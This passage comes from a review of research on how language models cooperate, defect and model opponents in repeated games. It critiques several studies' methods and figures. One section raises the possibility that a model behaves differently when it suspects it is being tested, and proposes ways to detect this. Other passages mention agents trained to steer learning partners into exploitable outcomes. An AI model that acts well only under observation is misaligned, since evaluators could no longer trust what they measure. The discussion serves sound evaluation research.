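| | Opponent chooses football | Opponent chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
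| **Agent chooses ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so the scripted opponent alternated between the two options. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so it matched the opponent in half the rounds and earned 50 points. Alternating with the opponent from the start would have earned 85.

When asked, GPT-4 correctly predicted the other player's next move from the fifth round onwards. It did so from the third round when the researchers showed it the same game as an outside observer. They then had it predict the opponent's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. With this prompting, GPT-4 began to alternate in the fifth round and matched the opponent in eight rounds out of ten, which comes to about 71 points.

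Predicting first was enough here because the alternating script, like the one-time defector, did not depend on the agent's moves. GPT-4 only had to choose the option it predicted the script would choose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that predicts the next move and picks the best single-round reply will always defect, however accurate its prediction, and a tit-for-tat opponent will then defect too.

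### Reading off a whole strategy

A few games may reveal very little of an agent's strategy. If both players cooperate throughout, the record contains no evidence of how either would respond to a defection. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided this problem by asking models directly about every possible outcome of the previous round.

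They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, using the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each model chose a first move 50 times, and a next move 50 times after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The table gives the number of cooperative choices for four of the models.

| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
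|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

GPT-4o's answers match grim trigger, as do the older GPT-4's. Claude's match a strategy called Forgiver, which defects only after a round in which its partner alone defected. GPT-5's answers fell between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift, and it cooperated 27 times out of 50 after exploiting its partner.

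With these frequencies, a researcher can calculate how a model should do against an opponent it has never met. Consider ten rounds against the one-time defector, and ten against a script that defects first and then copies its partner. These totals come from the strategies and Pal and colleagues' payoffs, not from games that anyone played:

| Strategy | One-time defector | Defects first, then copies |
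|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (grim trigger) | 45 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Forgiver) | 29 | 25 |
| Always cooperate | 27 | 27 |
| Always defect | 46 | 10 |

The strategies rank in the opposite order against the two opponents, so a test with only the first would favour the two harshest strategies, and a test with only the second would favour the gentlest.

Pal and colleagues also checked whether each strategy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no opponent can score higher against it than it scores against a copy of itself. All five strategies were equilibria in a game that never ends, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's were equilibria when the game had a 1% chance of stopping after each round.

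Claude's strategy shows why such a small change matters. Against Forgiver, a constant defector earns 5 points, then 1, then 5 again, because Forgiver returns to cooperation after a round of joint defection. This averages 3 points per round, the same as cooperation. If the game may stop at any time, getting the 5 first gives the defector a slight advantage. With a 50% chance of stopping after each round, constant defection earns an expected total of about 7.3 points and cooperation earns 6. Claude gave the same answers at every stopping probability tested, up to 50%.

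Llama's answers didn't change with the stopping probability either, but this is weaker evidence of a mistake. Once the prompt mentioned a chance of stopping, Llama played grim trigger. With these payoffs, cooperating with a grim-trigger player is a best response as long as the continuation probability is at least 0.5, and the researchers tested nothing lower. They would need to test lower probabilities to find out whether Llama ignores the game's expected length. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative in some situations as the game became more likely to stop.

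Five numbers can't fully describe how a model might play a real game. When Pal and colleagues showed the models the last two rounds, Claude sometimes defected after joint cooperation because its partner had exploited it in the round before, whereas its one-round strategy always cooperates after joint cooperation. An agent that sees the full history may differ even more from the strategy measured with short prompts.

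In ten-round games, all the models cooperated in every round when the prompt gave the length as at least ten rounds. When it gave the length as exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, which it did in every game. Defecting in the last round earns more whatever the partner does, so the other models earned less than they could have. Pal and colleagues describe this last-round cooperation as a failure, though the basic prompt told the models how their reward would be counted without telling them to maximise it. In a separate experiment, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defected almost always when an instruction to maximise their own points was added. Constant defection earns less than cooperation in a long game against a partner that reciprocates, so these models did not seem to be working out which plan would earn the most.

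Pal and colleagues also entered the strategies in 15 round-robin tournaments, one for each version of the experiment without a competitive or cooperative instruction. Claude's strategy won 12 of them. It could do so well because the other models nearly always cooperated at the start and kept cooperating. With the conventional payoffs, a constant defector could exploit Forgiver in any game with a chance of ending, so a tournament with a few constant defectors might have ended differently.

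### Agents that model the opponent and still lose

In *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026) test an earlier agent design called Hypothetical Mind, which models its opponent carefully but plays badly against tit-for-tat. A language model proposes hypotheses about the opponent's strategy and uses each one to predict the next move. A correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and the hypothesis's value moves 30% of the way towards that score. The agent relies on a hypothesis once its value reaches 0.7, which takes four correct predictions in a row when starting from zero.

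Liu and colleagues ran this agent on GPT-4o in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, players scored 6 points each for joint cooperation, 2 each for joint defection, and 10 for defecting alone. The agent defected because defecting scores more in a single round whatever the opponent does, tit-for-tat copied it, and both kept defecting. Against their version of tit-for-tat, which always defects in round ten, constant defection scores 28 points, while cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting would score 56.

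Their own design, Reflective Hypothetical Mind, adds a step in which the agent reviews its past decisions and revises its policy. The researchers report that it broke the cycle and restored cooperation, but their formula doesn't explain how. It measures regret by comparing the agent's move with the best alternative while holding the opponent's move fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the regret for defecting is therefore always zero, while the regret for cooperating is 4 points against a cooperator and 2 against a defector, which pushes the agent towards defection. If the extra step helped, the improvement probably came from GPT-4o's written reflections on the longer game.

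The comparison with simpler agents is also mixed. The new design earned the most against tit-for-tat, a constant defector, and a script called Surrender, which defects first and then cooperates permanently if the agent defects in return. Plain GPT-4o, with no opponent model, did best against grim trigger and against two language models prompted to act cooperatively or like a person. Each result is an average of only five games. Still, the set of opponents is well chosen, because an agent needs to retaliate against Surrender and avoid provoking grim trigger, and an agent with a fixed level of cooperativeness can't do both.

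*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) explains theoretically why an agent needs to do more than predict its opponent's next move. The agent has to infer the opponent's whole strategy, including how the opponent would react to moves the agent hasn't made, and compare plans over many future rounds. In Kang's method, the agent draws one hypothesis about the opponent at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and follows the plan that would do best if that hypothesis were true.

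This can produce a poor plan while the agent is unsure of its opponent, but Kang proves a limit on the loss. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the plan's expected payoff under the agent's beliefs falls short of the best plan's by at most the probability that two opponents drawn at random from those beliefs would differ. If the agent is 90% sure of tit-for-tat and gives the other 10% to one alternative, the limit is 0.18. The limit falls to zero as the agent becomes certain.

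The agent can become certain of its opponent's strategy only if that strategy is on its list and the moves it sees eventually rule out the others. Steady cooperation can prevent that. An agent that believes it faces tit-for-tat could cooperate forever with an unconditional cooperator and predict every move correctly. It would never learn that this opponent keeps cooperating after a defection, so it would earn 8 points a round instead of the 10 it could earn by defecting.

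In Kang's experiments, two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played each other for 200 rounds. The prompt told each copy to expect a particular cooperative strategy from the other, and Kang measured how often both players followed the cooperative path in rounds 161 to 180:

| Game | Choosing directly | Predicting the next move first | Comparing long-term plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 100% | 98.0% |
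| Battle of the Sexes | 0% | 0% | 92.5% |

The long-term planner also scored above 93% in three other games, in which the other two versions scored zero. This supports the theory, with one exception. An agent that chose the best single-round reply to its prediction should have defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where exploiting a cooperator earned 5 points and cooperating with one earned 3. Kang suggests that cooperation fits short-sighted reasoning if the agent is optimistic about its partner, but even an agent certain that its partner would cooperate would earn more in that round by defecting. The model must have reasoned some other way, perhaps by following the cooperative strategy that the prompt described.

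When Kang hid the payoffs and gave each agent only noisy observations of its own points, the version that predicted the next move fell from 100% to 0% in this game, and the long-term planner fell to 71.2%. Because one model was playing itself, these results show that two such agents can keep up a strategy they have both been told to expect, but not whether either could have discovered an unfamiliar opponent's strategy.

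### When the opponent learns too

Tit-for-tat reacts to the agent by a fixed rule, while a learning opponent revises its rule with experience. The agent's behaviour can therefore change how a learning opponent plays in later games. Opponent shaping is the use of this influence. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* introduced ShapeLLM, a method for training a language-model agent to influence another that is learning at the same time. The trained agents led learners into exploitable outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and improved coordination in the Stag Hunt.

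If an opponent learns from play, the agent can help produce the trait it is supposed to detect. Suppose a simple learner, playing with Akata and colleagues' payoffs, tries both moves for long stretches and then keeps the one that earned more. If the agent always defects, the learner earns nothing by cooperating and 5 points a round by defecting, so it learns to defect. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, the learner earns about 8 points a round over long stretches of cooperation and about 5 over long stretches of defection, so it learns to cooperate. An observer who met the learner afterwards would describe it as selfish in the first case and cooperative in the second.

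The experimenter can write down a memoryless opponent's intent or tit-for-tat's rule before the game starts. If the opponent is a learner, the answer to "Is your partner cooperative?" changes during play and depends on the agent. Kang points out that a learner with fixed starting beliefs and fixed methods of updating and deciding still follows a single strategy, with a definite response to every possible history. An answer key therefore exists in principle, but it has far too many entries to list.

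Experimenters can check some of an agent's predictions about a learning opponent by copying the opponent. They might pause a game after 30 rounds, ask the agent how the opponent would respond to five rounds of cooperation or five of defection, and then play out each case with a separate copy. If the opponent makes random choices, they will need many copies to get a reliable answer.

Scoring the agent's play is harder when the opponent learns, because the best plan may involve accepting losses now to teach the opponent something that helps the agent later. The experimenter can search for a better plan by running many alternatives, but can usually conclude only that the agent did worse than the best one they found. Checking whether the two players reach an equilibrium doesn't solve this problem. When the continuation probability is high enough, permanent joint defection and lasting joint cooperation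 can both be equilibria of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so an agent that taught its opponent to defect could still pass the check.

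## Checking that the game's wording or fame did not produce the result

Language models are trained on many explanations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the usual textbook answer is to defect. Defecting is also the best reply to any memoryless opponent whose moves always succeed, so a model can play perfectly against such an opponent by repeating the textbook answer, without using the opponent's moves.

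Experimenters can check whether the game's wording or fame produced the result by changing the game while keeping the opponent the same. This works best with a memoryless script, which can make the same moves in every version.

| What changes | What an agent that infers should do | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The moves get neutral names, such as J and F | Make the same moves and give the same answers to probes | It reacts to words such as "cooperate" |
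| The options appear in another order | The same | It prefers a position in the list |
| The payoffs change but the best reply doesn't | The same | It reacts to the size or look of the numbers |
| The payoffs and the best reply both change | Give the same answers but make different moves | It follows a habit or a remembered solution |
| The game has another cover story | Make the same moves and give the same answers | It takes its cue from the story |
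| The prompt is in another language | The same | It understands the rules or the record differently |
| The prompt reveals or hides the last round | The same with a memoryless opponent, but perhaps a late defection with one that reciprocates | It applies a rule about endings without considering the opponent |

### Names and order

Akata and colleagues reworded their Prisoner's Dilemma prompt to check whether the wording had caused GPT-4 to keep defecting after its opponent defected once. They shuffled the options, used other letters, expressed the payoffs as points, dollars or coins, and tried two cover stories. GPT-4 still kept defecting after a single defection. An odd phrase in the original prompt therefore probably didn't cause this behaviour, but GPT-4 could have recognised the Prisoner's Dilemma in every version.

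*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* used neutral letters and shuffled both the letters and their order. Shuffling stops a preference for one letter or position from biasing the average. To detect such a preference, researchers would also need to compare the model's choices under each order. The order of the players can matter too. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, found that the agent named first in the prompt leaned towards constant defection, while the second used a wider range of strategies.

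In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) varied action names and payoffs separately. Models from 2024 and 2025 played 16-round games against scripts and copies of themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 4 points if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 6 and the cooperator got 1. In the Stag Hunt, each player got 6 points if both hunted stag and 2 if both hunted hare. If only one hunted stag, the stag hunter got 1 and the hare hunter got 4. The researchers tested each set of payoffs with the usual Prisoner's Dilemma action names and with "stag" and "hare".

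Two of the paper's tables seem to have each other's captions. The one labelled as the renamed Prisoner's Dilemma has both players scoring 96, when joint cooperation in that game can earn only 64 each. The figures here assume that the captions are swapped. They are Mistral Large's average scores against itself with the plainest prompt, as a share of what joint cooperation would earn:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma names | Stag Hunt names |
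|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs** | 96% | 82% |
| **Stag Hunt payoffs** | 69% | 100% |

Mistral Large did better when the names and payoffs came from the same famous game, as we would expect if it relied partly on memory. The pattern also appeared when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but not with a third prompt. Each figure is an average of only five games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated fully with copies of themselves in all four versions when given the plainest prompt.

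Georgousis and colleagues also claim that new names alone made models much slower to recognise simple scripts. The same mix-up probably explains this result, because the slow recognition appears alongside scores that are impossible with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs.

### New payoffs with the same best reply

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change which strategy is best. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group as the 2025 study, tested whether it changes how models play. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played 1,800 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, each model against a copy of itself. The payoffs were penalties, so lower was better. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10.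 The researchers multiplied these penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10.

The share of play classified as constant defection fell from about 39% at the lowest stakes to 18% at the highest. GPT-4o's share fell from about 49% to 21%, while Mistral Large's changed by only a few percentage points. In a follow-up with three small open-weight models, cooperation also rose as the stakes increased from very low levels, but it levelled off or fell when the multiplier reached 100 or 1,000.

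The researchers contrast this with an evolutionary model, in which constant defection rises to about 97% at the highest stakes. Players in that model imitate successful strategies, and do so more reliably when payoff differences are larger. But an agent that calculates its own best reply has no reason to change its play in either direction, so by that standard GPT-4o failed the check.

Claude 3.5 Haiku may have been reacting to the numbers rather than the stakes. At the lowest stakes, the penalties included decimals such as 0.2 and 0.6, and the 2025 paper suggests that the model misread them in Vietnamese and tried to maximise its penalties. If the penalties are years in prison, an experimenter could write 0.2 years as 73 days, which changes the number but not the stakes. An opponent with a fixed script would also help, because two copies of the model playing each other also react to each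 other's moves.

### New payoffs with a different best reply

Georgousis and colleagues treat the switch from Prisoner's Dilemma to Stag Hunt payoffs as the more revealing change, since the agent has to work out its incentives again. Several models earned 96 points in the Stag Hunt when playing with copies of themselves, and the researchers take this as evidence that these models adapted. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 had already cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, earning 64 points. Their scores rose because cooperation earned more points in the Stag Hunt, and they didn't have to change any of their moves.

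Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking gives better evidence of adapting, although the paper describes it as unstable. With the plainest prompt, it averaged 32 points against its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the score each player gets if both always defect. With Stag Hunt payoffs and the same names, it averaged 68, so it must have cooperated much more. DeepSeek R1's average rose only from 37 to 44. R1 had little reason to be so cautious, because an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare can expect 3.5 points a round from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare.

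An agent can score well against a scripted opponent without inferring the script. When the script alternated between defecting and cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent could earn the maximum of 64 points by defecting every time. DeepSeek R1 averaged 62.6 with the plainest prompt. If the script also alternated in the Stag Hunt, an agent that predicted every move could have earned 64 there too, and one that hunted stag every time would have earned 56. With the same prompt, DeepSeek R1 averaged 47.8 in that game, and no model averaged more than 52.

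The paper's measure of "opponent comprehension" doesn't solve this problem. It is defined as the round after which the agent earns at least as much as its opponent in 90% of the remaining rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always defects never earns less than its opponent, so it counts as understanding every opponent from the first round.

### Stories and languages

Changing the cover story is an obvious check, but there is little evidence from it beyond Akata and colleagues' two stories. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* describes a plan to test cover stories but reports no large-scale test. Georgousis and colleagues cite earlier work in which weaker models relied on the story and overlooked the incentives.

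The 2026 paper by Huynh and colleagues used prompts in English, French, Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese, with native speakers translating them and checking the translations. The share of play classified as constant defection ranged from 22% in English to 30% in Arabic among the three larger models, and from 10% in Vietnamese to 34% in Arabic among the small models.

The researchers suggest that each language brings cultural associations with it, but their results don't give a stable ranking of languages. The main text of the 2025 paper names Arabic and then Vietnamese as the languages with the most constant defection, while its appendix names English. Models may also understand the rules less well in some languages. An experimenter could test this by replaying the same opponent in each language and asking the model to count its cooperative moves. If the counts differ, the model has trouble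 reading the record in some languages, regardless of their cultural associations.

### A known or unknown last round

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, the prompt always gave the number of rounds. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and stayed above 54% through round nine, but never cooperated in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds, compared with 10–20% for people in similar games. The paper suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but notes that Claude may instead not reason backward from the last round when making these choices.

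Gemini's sudden change could come from calculation or from remembering that players should defect in the last round. A Stag Hunt would help distinguish these explanations. If the partner has hunted stag reliably, the agent should still hunt stag in the last round, because switching to hare would lose it points. An agent that switches anyway is probably applying a lesson from the Prisoner's Dilemma to a game where it doesn't hold.

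Measuring the effect of announcing the end also requires games where the agent doesn't know when the end will come. Huynh and colleagues left this for future work. Pal and colleagues came closer by comparing "exactly ten" rounds with "at least ten", and only GPT-5 changed its play.

### Providers and model versions

A model's successor may fail checks that the model passed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate for OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 56.8% in version 3. The decline doesn't apply to all OpenAI models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

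These rates are not perfectly comparable because nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent, while the other 16 also played each other. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more when its partners do. The rate of cooperation after a partner has just cooperated is a fairer comparison, and the gap is even wider on that measure, from 2.1% for GPT-5 Nano to 92.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

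The same model's cooperation rate can vary widely between studies. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round against its copy in Georgousis and colleagues' study, and in all 50 trials after joint cooperation in Pal and colleagues' study. But in the 25-model study, it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its partner had cooperated. That study used neutral letters and pooled several games, and either difference could explain the lower rate.

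Two studies of Claude Sonnet 4 conflict in a similar way, possibly because of one line in the prompt. Pal and colleagues found the model highly cooperative except when they told it to maximise its own points. Georgousis and colleagues included such an instruction in their standard prompt and found much more defection. Experimenters should therefore keep the stated goal fixed when they change the wording, and publish the whole prompt.

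### Strategy labels that don't fit

Both papers by Huynh and colleagues use a classifier to name the strategy behind a model's moves. For the 2026 paper, the researchers generated 10,000 ten-round games in which one of four standard strategies played against a random opponent. The strategies were always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. A neural network learned to tell the four apart, with an F1 score of 0.984 when the strategies made mistakes in 5% of moves.

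That score comes from games in which the player used one of the four strategies. A language model may follow none of them, but the network still assigns it one of the four. The researchers kept only labels with at least 90% confidence, which covered 81% of the models' play. About a quarter of those records fitted more than one strategy.

High confidence doesn't solve the problem. GPT-4's unforgiving play matched grim trigger, which isn't among the four. The table compares its ten moves against each of Akata and colleagues' scripts with what the standard strategies would have done:

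| Opponent | Grim trigger's moves | Standard strategies that make the same moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperates ten times | Always cooperate; tit-for-tat; win-stay, lose-shift |
| Always defects | Cooperates once, then defects nine times | Tit-for-tat |
| Defects once, then cooperates | Cooperates once, then defects nine times | Win-stay, lose-shift |

The same player would therefore get different labels against different opponents, and all of them would be wrong. Suppose a classifier starts with the four strategies equally likely and assumes a 5% error rate. In each of the last two rows, it would assign about 95% probability to the wrong strategy, enough for the label to pass the 90% filter, because the only serious alternative is a constant defector that cooperated by mistake in the first round.

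Llama 3.3 in the 25-model study is also hard to label. It cooperated in 22.2% of rounds after its partner defected, more often than after its partner cooperated. "Always defect" would be the closest of the four labels, but it would hide this unusual pattern.

Huynh and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that four categories can miss hybrid strategies. Adding grim trigger and a "none of these" option would help. Researchers can also test a label by using it to predict the model's moves against a new opponent. If GPT-4 played win-stay, lose-shift, it would keep returning to cooperation against a constant defector, but it never did.

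### When the model knows it is a test

A model may also play differently because it thinks someone is evaluating it. Researchers usually state in the prompt that it is playing a game. The 2025 paper's prompt for a three-player game even calls it a public goods game, although an optional instruction bars agents from calling it a game in their messages.

Recognising a famous game is a different problem from suspecting an evaluation. A model could repeat the textbook answer regardless of whether it thinks it is being watched, or cooperate to make a good impression in a game it has never seen. Claude's cooperation in the last round could reflect a stable preference or an attempt to behave well under observation, and its moves alone can't show which.

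Experimenters could put the same payoffs into an ordinary work task, such as deciding whether to share computing time with another agent, and compare the model's choices there with those in the game. They could ask a separate copy of the model whether the task looks like an evaluation, so that the question doesn't affect play. If the model chooses differently only in versions that the copies identify as tests, suspicion of a test is a likely cause, though those versions may differ from the others in other ways too.

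### A worked check

One example uses a memoryless opponent that chooses the cooperative move 75% of the time and always carries out the move it chooses. The agent plays four 50-round games against the same sequence of opponent moves, with no memory of the other games.

In two games, the players are hunters choosing between stag and hare. In the other two, they are growers who can load a shared lorry, which leaves only if both load it, or sell at the farm gate. The growers' options are labelled Q and X in the prompt. In all four games, each player gets 10 points if both cooperate, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. The safe choice earns 6 points in one version of each story and 9 in the other.

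Cooperating earns 7.5 points a round on average, so it is the best reply when the safe choice earns 6 points but not when it earns 9. After 25 rounds, the opponent's observed rate of cooperation is on the correct side of the threshold above which cooperating is the best reply about 93% of the time in the first case and 97% in the second, so the experimenter can score the second half of each game.

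These are the points per round that different agents should earn on average once they have settled:

| Agent | Hunters, safe choice pays 6 | Hunters, safe choice pays 9 | Growers, safe choice pays 6 | Growers, safe choice pays 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the opponent's rate and calculates | 7.5 | 9 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Remembers "hunt stag" but plays safe in an unfamiliar story | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 9 |
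| Recognises a Stag Hunt in any wording and always cooperates | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Calculates but assumes even odds | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The agent that infers changes its move when the payoffs change, but not when only the story changes. When asked how often the opponent cooperates, it should also answer close to 75% in all four games.

An agent that copies its partner's usual move would get the same scores as the one that always cooperates. Their scores would differ against a second opponent that cooperates only 25% of the time. The copier would switch to the safe choice and earn 6 or 9 points a round, while an agent still following the remembered advice to hunt stag would earn 2.5.

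## How far the results carry over to real cooperation

An agent that passes every check so far can estimate how often its partner cooperates, allow for the partner's failures, and choose the move that earns the most points. Working with colleagues on software or negotiating a sale also takes skills that a silent game with two moves can't test.

### What the two games leave out

| Missing from the games | What an agent may have to do in real work | Conclusion that the omission weakens |
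|---|---|---|
| Talk | Ask about plans, make promises, settle misunderstandings | An agent that rarely cooperates in silence would rarely cooperate in a team |
| Dividing work | Decide who does what and whose work to check | An agent that recognises an unskilled partner knows what to do about it |
| Choosing partners | Keep a good partner and replace a bad one | Playing safe is the right response to a selfish partner |
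| More than two parties | Judge several partners whose actions affect one another | Judging each partner correctly is enough to choose well |
| Unclear goals | Work out what counts as success, and for whom | The agent would recognise a cooperative act without a payoff table |
| Partners who pretend | Ask whether a good record is sincere | Past cooperation is good evidence of future cooperation |

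The number of partners matters even if all are honest and predictable. Suppose a stag hunt needs everyone, a stag is worth 5 points to each hunter, and a hare is worth 2. Each partner independently hunts stag 85% of the time and never fails. With one such partner, hunting stag earns the agent 4.25 points on average. With six, all of them join the hunt only 38% of the time, so hunting stag earns an average of 1.9 points and the agent should hunt hare. An agent that applied what it had learned from games with one partner could correctly judge all six to be cooperative and still wrongly hunt stag.

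The games also give the agent no way to help its partner. If a willing partner keeps failing in the Stag Hunt, the agent can only hunt hare or keep losing points. On a real team, the agent could explain the task again, check the partner's work, or give the partner an easier job. The difference between unwilling and unskilled partners matters most when the agent can help, because help is wasted on a partner that doesn't intend to contribute.

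### The same knowledge can help or exploit

An agent can use inference to predict what its partner will probably do, but not to decide what its own goals should be. An agent that knows its partner will cooperate can rely on that cooperation or exploit it, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma exploiting it earns more points.

A small change to the agent's goal shows how the two combine. Suppose that an agent values each point its partner earns at a fraction *a* of one of its own. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from Akata and colleagues, cooperating instead of defecting loses the agent 2 points if the partner cooperates and 5 if it defects. The partner gains 8 points in the first case and 5 in the second. If the partner cooperates with probability w, the agent should therefore cooperate when

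a(5 + 3w) > 5 − 3w

| Value of a partner's point | Best move if w is 0.15 | Best move if w is 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defect | Defect |
| 0.5 | Defect | Cooperate |
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

All three agents can have the same perfect estimate of w, but only one of them, the agent that values its partner's points half as much as its own, needs it to choose a move, because its best move changes when w passes 5/9. The other two would play the same way without it. The rate of cooperation is therefore poor evidence of whether an agent has insight into its partner.

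Experimenters can separate skill from disposition by having an agent play the same opponents under three conditions: told to maximise its own points, told to maximise both players' total, and given no goal. The first two have right answers, so they test whether the agent can use what it infers about its opponents. The third shows what the agent does when nobody tells it whose points count. The instruction can make a large difference, as it did when Pal and colleagues told models to maximise their own points.

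### Trait profiles in team tasks

Abdurahman and colleagues also tested Explicit Trait Inference (ETI) on MultiAgentBench, a public set of tasks for teams of language-model agents. They used four kinds of task:

- In coding, three agents worked on shared code, either as equals or under a central planner.
- In research, five agents wrote a proposal together.
- In bargaining, buyers and sellers negotiated over a product and could switch partners.
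- In Werewolf, nine agents played a party game in which villagers try to identify and vote out the werewolves hidden among them.

These tasks have much that the small games lack, including conversation, division of work and, in Werewolf, partners who lie about which side they are on.

The researchers ran each scenario 100 times with two small models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. The comparison agents already had task-specific instructions to reason step by step. In some versions, one model acted while the other wrote the trait profiles. The table gives the task scores.

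| Task | GPT-4o-mini agents, no profiles | With GPT-4o-mini's profiles | With Qwen's profiles | Qwen agents, no profiles | With GPT-4o-mini's profiles | With Qwen's profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 25.3 | 29.5 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 55.8 |
| Bargaining | 57.2 | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.1 | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| Coding as equals | 51.2 | 53.3 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 56.4 | 56.8 |
| Coding under a planner | 45.8 | 50.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 53.0 |
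| Research | 69.8 | 68.3 | 70.3 | 62.8 | 76.0 | 70.0 |

Profiles helped most in Werewolf, where the score of GPT-4o-mini agents rose by 44% when Qwen wrote the profiles. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen agents also both did better at coding under a planner. But Qwen agents improved at research and not at coding as equals, and GPT-4o-mini agents gained almost nothing in research or bargaining. The worst result was in bargaining, where the score of Qwen agents fell by 3.4 points when GPT-4o-mini wrote the profiles. The abstract's range of 3–29% improvement leaves out both this loss and the 44% gain.

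The benchmark also gives a coordination score, based largely on another model's ratings of how well the agents planned and communicated. This score rose by up to 42%, but it fell from 77.5 to about 70 for GPT-4o-mini agents in bargaining. That drop contradicts the claim in the paper's text that coordination improved in all settings. Higher coordination scores also didn't always come with better work. When Qwen agents coding as equals had their own profiles, their coordination score rose from 74.3 to 86.5 while their task score fell slightly. GPT-4o-mini agents in research showed the same pattern. Agents with profiles talk more about each other, and the judging model may rate that highly even if it doesn't improve the code or the proposal.

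Some of the Werewolf results are also less certain than the paper suggests. With profiles from their own model, GPT-4o-mini villagers won 32% of games instead of 26%, a difference the paper marks as statistically significant. If each version was tested in 100 independent games, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. The rise from 26% to 44% with Qwen's profiles is much harder to attribute to chance.

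### Who wrote the profiles

Swapping the model that writes the profiles is the most informative part of the experiment. Both models' profiles add the same sort of text to the prompt, so any difference in their effect should come from what the profiles say. In Werewolf, Qwen's profiles helped both kinds of agent more than GPT-4o-mini's did. Qwen's ratings also separated villagers from werewolves more clearly, while GPT-4o-mini tended to rate everyone fairly well. In one bargaining example, a seller refused to change its price. Qwen rated its adaptability 2 out of 7, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.

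Abdurahman and colleagues conclude that informative profiles drive the gains and that profiles written by GPT-4o-mini often bring little or no benefit. The Werewolf results fit this conclusion, but the research results do not, because Qwen agents did best there with GPT-4o-mini's profiles. In coding, the two writers' profiles worked about equally well. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that error messages there make a partner's ability hard to misjudge.

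The agents also appear to have used the ratings. Villagers were more likely to vote out players they had rated malicious and less likely to vote out those they had rated trustworthy. This alone is weak evidence of cause, since a suspicious remark could lead an agent both to give the speaker a low rating and to vote against them. Together with the effect of swapping profiles, it makes a reasonable case that the ratings influenced votes. A werewolf could use the same ratings to choose competent villagers to kill.

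In one coding example, an agent distinguished a teammate's intent from its ability but made little use of the difference. After repeated syntax errors, the teammate received 1 out of 7 for all four competence traits but 4 for working towards the team's goal. The plan that Abdurahman and colleagues print gave all the work to the other two agents. It would have been the same if the teammate had been competent but unwilling. Pairing the teammate with a reviewer would have made use of both ratings.

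### What the profiles cost

Token use (roughly, the amount of text the models read and write) about doubled in some tasks. In the research task, it rose from 60,000 to 131,000 tokens a run for GPT-4o-mini agents with their own profiles, and from 66,000 to 121,000 for Qwen agents. It more than doubled for both models when agents worked as equals on the coding task. The extra cost was less than one US cent a run at GPT-4o-mini's prices, and up to about 13 cents at larger models' prices. Much of the increase came from extra messages between agents.

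The extra text also makes the gains harder to interpret, because the comparison agents didn't get a similar allowance for discussion or checking. Comparing profile writers partly addresses this in Werewolf, but it doesn't show whether a coding team would have gained as much by spending the same number of tokens on another round of tests.

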